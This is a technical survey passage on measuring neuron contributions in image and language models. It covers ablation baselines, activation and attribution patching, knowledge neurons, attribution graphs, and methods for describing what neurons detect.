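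The comparison favours Neuron Shapley, though, because its values are averages of what the test measures, the loss of accuracy when filters are set to their mean values, whereas conductance explains the logits of individual pictures. Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to repair a gender classifier, and the advantage there is easier to interpret. They removed the filters that most reduced the classifier's accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. On other faces from the set, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, compared with 88.7% when they used conductance to choose the filters.

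The main drawback is the amount of computation. The Inception-v3 values took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou put this at about 45 million forward passes, but they describe 3,000 rounds, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, which would come to roughly a tenth as many passes, each on a batch of 128 pictures. They say conductance takes about as long, at 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each filter. Shrikumar and colleagues' procedure scores a whole layer with one backward pass per step, so their 100 pictures and 50 steps would need only about 5,000 passes per layer.

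Stopping early also makes the values mostly describe a filter's effect in a nearly intact network. Removing around 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so almost all the sampled drops in performance come from networks that still have at least 90% of their filters.

### Predicting the effect of removing a group

A stricter check is whether the scores predict the effect of removing an arbitrary group of neurons. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) repeatedly removed a random 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters by setting their weights to zero. For each image, they measured the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, then correlated it with the margin predicted by adding up the remaining filters' scores.

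Ablating filters one at a time gave scores with an average correlation of 0.34. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three networks tested. The paper's own method, COAR, reached 0.65. It removes many random groups of filters and fits a linear regression to the results, so each filter's score is its average effect when other filters are also missing. For ResNet-50, COAR used 100,000 random removals, each requiring a forward pass for every picture explained. Cutting that number by a factor of two to five caused little loss.

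COAR was fitted to the same kind of removal that it had to predict, so it was bound to have an advantage. Conductance was at a disadvantage because its scores sum to the change in output in each layer, so adding scores from 49 layers counts the same evidence many times. The low correlations show that conductance poorly predicts the effect of damage spread across a whole network, but they don't contradict its good results within one layer.

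### What to put in the neuron's place

A neuron always has some activation, so removing it means choosing a value to replace that activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 for the dog logit. The other activations in the table are invented.

| Replacement | New activation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean over many pictures | 3 | 0.5 |
| Activation for the baseline input | 1 | 1.5 |
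| Activation for another picture | 6 | −1 |

All four scores are correct, but they compare the neuron with different baselines. Setting the neuron to zero measures what it adds compared with being inactive, and setting it to its mean measures what it adds compared with a typical picture. Copying its value from another picture measures the difference between the two pictures, so even the sign of the score can change. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that copying a value can also flip a decision that no single ablation would flip. If the neuron is almost inactive in this picture and very active in the other, copying the other value can change the output much more than setting the neuron to zero.

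Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. For a neuron whose activation normally stays between 3 and 5, zero is a strong and unusual signal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the activation carried to later layers. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make those layers treat the input as a different one or behave in ways they never did in training.

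To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that harms the output least. They tested this in the language model GPT-2 small on attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger units than neurons. The model had to work out from a sentence which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a value from another, randomly chosen input. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage entirely to spoofing. If this also holds for neurons, most of the damage that zero ablation measures has little to do with losing the neuron's information. However, finding the best constant requires a separate optimisation for every component.

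The replacement can also affect which scoring method does best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods for pixels by how fast the class score fell when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, and the ranking changed considerably with the replacement. They prove this happens even in a linear model. If the test sets pixels to zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods. If it adds random noise, the plain gradient is best, because the effect of the noise depends on a pixel's weight, not its value. The same reasoning applies to neurons, which is another reason to be careful with the 0.92 and 0.99 in the first table.

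### Activations the network never produces

Replacing one neuron's activation while leaving the others alone can create a combination that no real input would. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation and that the output is

$$F=y_1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-y_1-0.5)$$

For real inputs, y₂ − y₁ is zero, so the second term contributes nothing. With both activations at 1, the output is 1. If we set y₁ to zero, the difference becomes 1, the second term becomes active, and the output rises to 5. The resulting ablation score of −4 suggests that y₁ strongly opposes the class, even though y₁ is the neuron that produces the output for real inputs.

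*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying activations from other inputs can still produce combinations outside the normal range. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both occur. But taking the first neuron's value from one input and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Some combination will fall outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

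Such activations are not always harmful. If later layers ignore the unusual part, the test result is still valid. Grant and colleagues worry about cases where the unusual part activates a hidden pathway, particularly if the output then changes as the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) develops detectors for these cases and tests them where the true mechanism is known. Picard and colleagues found that the pixel replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural inputs, and this trade-off probably applies to neurons too.

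### A checking procedure

1. Choose the output, the pictures and the layer before looking at any scores.
2. Test the same neurons for every method. The top ten from each method plus a random sample is a reasonable set.
3. Use the baseline of the scores as the replacement value. For conductance or DeepLIFT, this is each neuron's activation for the baseline input. Then repeat the test with the mean.
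4. Remove the neurons one at a time and compare the changes with the scores. Report the average error as well as the correlation, because scores that are all twice too large still have a correlation of 1.
5. Remove the top 5, 10 and 20 together, and compare the change with the sum of their scores. Remove equally large random groups from the same layer as a control. If the group matters much more than the single removals suggested, suspect redundancy.
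6. Keep only the top neurons and replace the rest, to see whether they are enough for the prediction.
7. Repeat the single removals on a second set of pictures. If the ranking changes completely, score channels or larger groups instead.
8. If two replacement values favour different methods, report both results. For a few filters that really matter, estimate Shapley values within the layer.

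## Contribution scores in language models

Researchers developed most of the methods above on image classifiers. The same formulas work in language models, but the layers are connected differently, and text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. Language models also have so many neurons that testing each one separately is often impractical, so much of the research is about estimates that need less computation.

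### Positions, the residual stream and a second prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a logit to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the list:

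$$r^{(l)}=r^{(l-1)}+a^{(l)}+m^{(l)}$$

Here r is the list at one position after layer l, a is the attention block's result and m is the feed-forward block's. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A neuron in an early layer can affect the output directly, because its contribution stays in the sum, and indirectly, because later layers take the sum as input.

The neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks, and each has a separate activation at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

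The usual baseline is a second prompt that differs from the first in one fact. Kramár and colleagues pair "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "City: Beijing, Country:". Both prompts have the same format and ask for a country, so comparing them isolates the effect of the city. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend replacing a city with another city when scoring the words of a prompt. If we replaced only the token "Palm" in "Palm Coast", we might get a city that doesn't exist, and the model could respond unexpectedly.

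### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the log probability of "Spain".
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but give one neuron at one position its value from the Beijing run.
4. Record how much the log probability of "Spain" changes.

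The result is the neuron's ablation score with the sign reversed, using the neuron's activation on another input as the replacement value. We can also copy the activation in the other direction, from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run, to see whether the neuron can restore the answer "Spain". The two directions can give different results. In the table, both neurons have an activation of 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second.

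| Copy one neuron's activation | Change in min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | Change in y₁ · y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From the second prompt into the first | 0 | −1 |
| From the first prompt into the second | 1 | 0 |

Copying into the first prompt misses neurons that can stand in for each other. Copying into the second misses neurons that only work together.

Each measurement takes a forward pass, so testing every neuron at every position would take billions of passes in a model like Chinchilla.

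### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations, the same approximation as for ablation scores. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many neurons there are. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same between the two activations. Suppose a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 3 and the output is min(y, 2):

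| Method | Gradient used | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching from y = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Attribution patching from y = 3, reported as the rise from 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 on average | 2 |
| Activation patching | None | 2 |

The true change is 2. Attribution patching overestimates it when starting from 0, because it doesn't account for the output leveling off. When starting from 3, where the output is flat, it estimates that the neuron has no effect.

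Kramár and colleagues focus on the second kind of error, in which an important component gets a score near zero. They rank the components with attribution patching, then measure the top ones with activation patching. The second step shows when a component's score was too high, but a component with too low a score may never reach that step. AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, corrects two causes of these low scores.

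Attention is one reason gradients can misestimate the effect of patching. The model sets how much information one position receives from another by comparing a query with a key, both lists of numbers, and a softmax turns the resulting score into a weight. Suppose two positions have scores of 6 and 0, and patching a key lowers the first score to 0. The first position's attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.015, because the softmax is almost flat there. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

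The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0, it is off by only a ninth, but the estimated total is zero. In a step called GradDrop, AtP\* runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct effect. GradDrop helps less when the user averages over many pairs of prompts, since the cancellation depends on the particular pair.

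The improved method can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked ones and use the results to calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be.

### Integrated gradients and a second-order correction

Integrated gradients is exact in the min(y, 2) example, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. Completeness guarantees this whenever a single neuron's activation changes and everything else stays fixed. But activation patching gives the same number with one forward pass, so integrated gradients saves computation only if all the neurons in a layer change together and share the same passes. The scores then divide up the joint effect, as in the straight path through a layer, and no longer predict the effect of patching a single neuron.

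Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a term for how the gradient changes. For a single neuron that changes by δ, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat I=F'(y)\,\delta+\tfrac12F''(y)\,\delta^2$$

For F = y², as y goes from 1 to 3, the first term is 2 × 2 = 4 and the second is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. They sum to 8, which is the true change. For min(y, 2), the correction is zero at both ends, so it doesn't help unless the program divides the path into several steps.

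They compared the estimates with activation patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. The table shows these errors, in percent, for five of the combinations. In the recipient task, the model identifies who receives an object.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
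|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

Across all 14 combinations, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. The correction works well on the recipient task in two of these three models, but it hardly helps with facts. Integrated gradients hardly helps with facts either, which is surprising because it should approach the true effect along a component's own path. This may be because the function changes very sharply between the steps, or because the measurements don't quite match. The factual tests also replaced a token with a random one, a much less natural change than swapping one name for another.

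For neurons, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7% when it used activations after the nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the output being nearly linear in those activations. The correction also requires two backward passes for each component. Activation patching measures a component's exact effect with one forward pass, so it seems the better choice for a short list of doubtful cases.

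### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used contribution scores to look for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave the language model BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score each neuron, they integrated the gradient of the correct answer's probability as the neuron's activation went from zero to its actual value. As defined, this score equals the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero. But they report taking 13.3 seconds per fact for nine prompts, which is far too fast for changing the activations of 36,864 neurons one at a time, so their program presumably changed many together.

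"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that didn't recur across most wordings of the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to the wording. Across 27,738 facts, an average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

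| Neurons chosen by | Change in correct probability when set to zero | Change when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

The large difference between the rows is more evidence that the most active neurons aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Dai and colleagues also changed the weights attached to these neurons to update facts and erase relations without retraining the model, and called the results promising.

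However, a 29% drop in probability need not change the answer. If "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.43, it can still be the most likely word. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that editing the neurons' activations shifted probabilities but seldom changed the model's choice. They also applied the search to grammar. One neuron had high scores for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". The search therefore finds neurons for grammatical number as easily as for capitals, so finding such neurons is weak evidence of stored knowledge. Niu and colleagues think feed-forward blocks hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

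They also question how well editing methods work in general, including a later one that changes weights in the middle layers. Earlier research found that edits carried over to reworded prompts about 90% of the time, but to facts that follow from the edit only about 50% of the time. For example, if an edit moves a person's university from Dublin to Boston, the model should also change the city where that person studied. Niu and colleagues found even worse results when they reversed a statement or used synonyms.

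More recent papers add to the doubts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) attributes the limited effect of knowledge neurons to facts being spread over many neurons, some of which contribute very little. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to one layer and 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to the same group of 27, when chance would give about 0.18. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons steer the model towards function words, while attention carries the fact. But the test is small. Removing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, so the increase may come from interactions among the 20 neurons, or from a ranking that ignores the sign of the scores.

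*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) partly supports the idea. It searched for neurons using different questions about the same person or thing, and often found a few in early layers that gave the model access to facts it had learned about that entity. It didn't find such neurons for every entity, and the model may also be able to access the same facts in other ways.

### Attribution graphs

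Attribution graphs show how parts of a model work together, which a list of important neurons doesn't. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from features instead of neurons, because many neurons respond to unrelated concepts. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks using only a small number of active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

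To explain the answer to one prompt, they fix the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values from the original model. They also add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and features now affect each other in a simple way. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

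where a_s is the activation of feature s and w is the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t. All the connections into a feature add up to its input, so an attribution graph applies the "weight times value" rule for linear models at every step. The researchers then remove weak nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

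For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote its word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG".

The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the original and the substitute had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers.

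Much of the behaviour stays unexplained. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the largest transcoder for the small model produced the same top token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's words and the rest from error nodes. For an oddly capitalised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

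Fixing the attention weights also leaves part of the model's answer unexplained. When a prompt asks when the Second World War ended and offers three dates, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it determined that option B, 1945, was right. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have nevertheless replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

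### Circuits in ordinary neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features gave much better graphs than neurons. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team selected neurons for this comparison by how active they were. Arora's team instead selected neurons by how much they contributed, in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

Their test was subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". The number to explain was the difference between the logits of the matching verb forms, such as "are" and "is". They kept the neurons with the highest scores, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured how much of the difference survived:

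$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

If the average difference m is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron replaced and 4.8 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. Keeping about 200 neurons brought the faithfulness close to 1. Removing only those neurons eliminated nearly all of the difference, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary.

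Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and needed more neurons than RelP for the same result. RelP gave the best scores and needs only one backward pass, during which it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. For a function like min(y, 2), that number equals DeepLIFT's multiplier with a zero baseline.

Arora and colleagues then examined how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, still too many for a person to read in full. From these, the researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Across 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually switched the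 answer from the capital to the state. The groups match those Anthropic had found with transcoders in another model, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and adjusted the strength of the change for each group.

These studies start with a task that people have chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that contribute together across ten million prompts. For each prompt, they scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by gradient times activation and kept the top five in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected, used a clustering program to find groups, and tested the groups on another ten million prompts.

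One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts where the group mattered, the researchers kept some of the six and removed almost all the other neurons in those layers. The table shows the resulting KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original and is 0 if they don't change.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
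|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.07 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
| The other four, without that pair | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron from this group does almost no damage, so a real model can have the same redundancy as min(y₁ + y₂, 1). Other groups depend more on single neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

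Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if, in at least one layer, removing a group of at most 128 neurons changes the prediction and keeping the group roughly preserves it. By this measure they explained 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. If one group has to account for at least 12 layers, the share falls to 3.3%. Most of the explained prompts involve common phrases, suppressed words, formatting or grammar, and only 2.9% involve retrieval or computation. Some of the roughly 90% of prompts still unexplained may depend on larger groups. The search also covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that affect the prediction from earlier tokens.

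## Finding out what an important neuron responds to

A contribution score can show that a neuron mattered, but not what it detects. Arora and colleagues could sort a language model's neurons into groups such as "Texas" because they had a written description of each neuron. Researchers get such descriptions by studying the inputs that activate a neuron, and their methods differ in how they choose those inputs and who writes the description.

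### Real examples and synthetic images

The simplest method is to run many pictures or sentences through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look for what the top ones have in common. Dhamdhere and colleagues sorted by conductance instead, so their examples show where a filter influenced the prediction, not just where it was active. In GoogLeNet, they found one filter with high conductance for glare and another with high conductance for red regions, both across pictures of different classes. A filter they selected for "meerkat" also had high conductance for pictures of the titi, a small monkey, and one selected for "cheeseburger" also had high conductance for bagels, so naming these filters after the class they were selected for would be too narrow.

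A program can also create an image that strongly activates the neuron. It starts with an arbitrary image, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* when they created images to match whole patterns of activation. They got readable images by building each one from wave patterns instead of separate pixels and by shifting or distorting it slightly at every step.

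Synthetic images help separate things that occur together in photographs. If a neuron's top photographs all show skiers on snow, we can't tell from them whether it responds to the skiers or the snow. But one synthetic image shows only one way of activating the neuron, and some neurons respond strongly to very different things. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that the technique tends not to work for every neuron, so it may leave some important ones unexplained.

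### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection replaces the human judge with a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "head" or "grass". For each channel, a program finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above that level. The score for channel k and concept c is the intersection over union:

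$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels in picture x marked for channel k, and L_c(x) is the set that people labelled with concept c. The channel gets the name of the concept with the highest score.

Suppose a channel's marks cover 3,000 pixels, all of them on dogs. The "head" labels cover 4,000 pixels and share 2,000 with the channel, so "head" scores 2,000/5,000 = 0.4. The "dog" labels cover 20,000 pixels, including all 3,000 that the channel marks, but "dog" scores only 3,000/20,000 = 0.15. The formula also gives lower scores to concepts that fill a lot of space. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, even a perfect sky detector can score only about 0.05, because its marks cover just 0.5% of all pixels.

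The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and a single label doesn't suit a channel that responds to several things. A later method, Compositional Explanations, searches for logical formulas such as "cat OR dog". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the search to weaker activations by finding separate formulas for different ranges of activation. This describes more of the neuron's behaviour, but it can produce 15 concepts per neuron, which is hard to take in.

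*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the need for a fixed set of labels. For the paper, 100 people rated explanations of 60 neurons. Some raters gave "bird" high marks for precision even though most of the pictures showed just heads or just wings. People may therefore accept a label broader than what the neuron detects.

### From the neuron back to the pixels

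An image that strongly activates a neuron usually contains many things, and neuron attribution can show which of them activated the neuron. Per-input conductance instead shows which pixels affected the prediction through that neuron.

Concept relevance propagation combines a heatmap for each channel with examples of what the channel responds to. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each neuron passes its share down in proportion to what the neurons below contributed to its activation. If a neuron's share is 3, and two neurons below contributed 4 and 2 to it, they receive 2 and 1. Concept relevance propagation adds a filter:

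1. Divide the class's logit among the channels of a chosen layer.
2. Keep the share of one channel and set the others in that layer to zero.
3. Continue down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
4. Collect other pictures in which the channel had a large share, and crop them to the parts that its heatmaps mark.

This can distinguish the two networks in the earlier example that had the same heatmap for a cat, one because of its stripes and the other because of its orange fur.

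*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* applies the method to a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but couldn't show whether colour or shape mattered. The separate channels included one for red spots, one for black eyes and two for dots. Dots mattered most, and the heatmaps for the dot channels marked the bird's body. The researchers chose the channels' names after looking at the example pictures, so the names are a matter of judgement.

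Step 4 selects pictures by relevance because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. The selected pictures can also differ by class, since a network may use the same channel for different purposes.

### The negation filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues used these steps together to study negation in a sentiment network. Each filter in the network scans a review in windows of three to six words and keeps its strongest response. Almost all the filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. The researchers started with the three filters whose high conductance for "this is not good" came mainly from the words "not good".

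One sentence can't show whether these filters respond to negation in general, so the researchers searched about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and published eight in which any of the three had high conductance. Three contain "not", as in "if not memorable". Three others weaken a claim with words like "barely", "mildly" or "minimal". The remaining two seem to be errors, including one that praises "an engaging criminal romp". "Negation or weakening" therefore describes these filters better than "negation" alone.

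The filters for "not bad" gave cleaner results. Nine of the ten published sentences contain "never", "no", "not" or a contraction such as "can't". The tenth calls a film "slightly less successful" than its predecessor.

Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it. The examples make this plausible, but they don't show how many negated sentences fail to activate the filters, or how common negation is in the collection. Comparing the examples with randomly chosen sentences would help. A more direct test would be to remove the filters and see whether the network misclassifies "not good".

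### How much the strongest activations explain

Many naming methods use only the inputs that activate a neuron most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (a measure of prediction error) changed for each ImageNet validation picture. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the pictures that activated the channel most.

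| Most activating pictures | Share of all pictures | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

A picture in the top 100 contributes about eight times as much to the effect as an average one, but the top 100 together account for only 1.5% of it. One popular naming method, MILAN, uses 15 pictures per neuron, and another, CLIP-Dissect, uses 100.

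A label based on top examples can therefore be correct but miss most of what the neuron does. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Existing methods described only the snow. If this neuron had a high contribution score for a picture of a dog, the label "snow" would wrongly suggest that the network was relying on the background.

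The table may exaggerate how much weak activations matter. Setting a channel to zero can itself harm the model's predictions if the channel's activation is normally well above zero, and the total also includes every tiny change in the loss. Strong activations seem to matter more in at least one recent language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. But these activations were already the closest to zero, so the two experiments don't measure the same thing.

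### Descriptions written by a language model

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated both the naming and the checking. They showed GPT-4 five text passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. In the second step, which they called simulation, they gave GPT-4 only the description and some new passages and had it predict the neuron's activations. A good description should lead to accurate predictions. But on randomly chosen passages, most descriptions scored close to zero in a test that put the predicted activations into the model.

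Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation to images. They also proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled, fitted to the neuron's whole range of activations. They compared this with older methods on the last block of ResNet-50.

| Source of the description | Correlation between predicted and real activations | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
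| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, using human labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, using an image-text model | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The ablation score measures how close the network's loss stays to its original value when predicted activations replace the real ones. A score of 1 means that the loss doesn't change, and 0 means that the predictions work no better than the neuron's average activation. Even the best method scored 0.073, so its descriptions missed nearly all of the variation that affected the network's loss. The image-text model might have had an advantage because a similar model made the predictions, but it still came out ahead when Oikarinen and Weng used a different kind of model to make them.

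Tigges and colleagues report much better results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Another model could use the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, the predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

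These figures aren't comparable with the 0.073, because they come from a different network and the repair test covers only strong activations. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description such as "place names in the United States" would separate a Texas neuron's passages from most random text even if the neuron didn't respond to any other state.

Having people check descriptions is slow and imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 to check one description of one neuron, with three raters for each of 180 inputs. With that budget, the expected error in the estimated correlation is roughly 20% to 25%.

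### Whether neurons are the right unit

All of these methods assume that a short description can capture a neuron's role. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one GoogLeNet neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition.

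In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Principal components are the combinations of neurons along which a layer's activations vary most. In the first fully connected layer, it took 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variation, but only 42 components. In most layers, removing the components that varied most also reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons that varied most.

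Components necessarily do better in the first comparison, because they concentrate as much variation as possible in as few directions as possible. If two neurons always have the same activation, one component captures all of their variation, while each neuron captures only half. This may also explain part of the second result, because removing that component removes both neurons, so neither can compensate for the loss of the other. The size of the gap still shows how much AlexNet's neurons overlap.

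For the user study, the researchers created rows of images in which the value of a neuron or component went from low to high. They showed 22 people each row next to a shuffled copy and asked which one changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The task tests whether people can see an order in the images, but not whether they can say what is changing.

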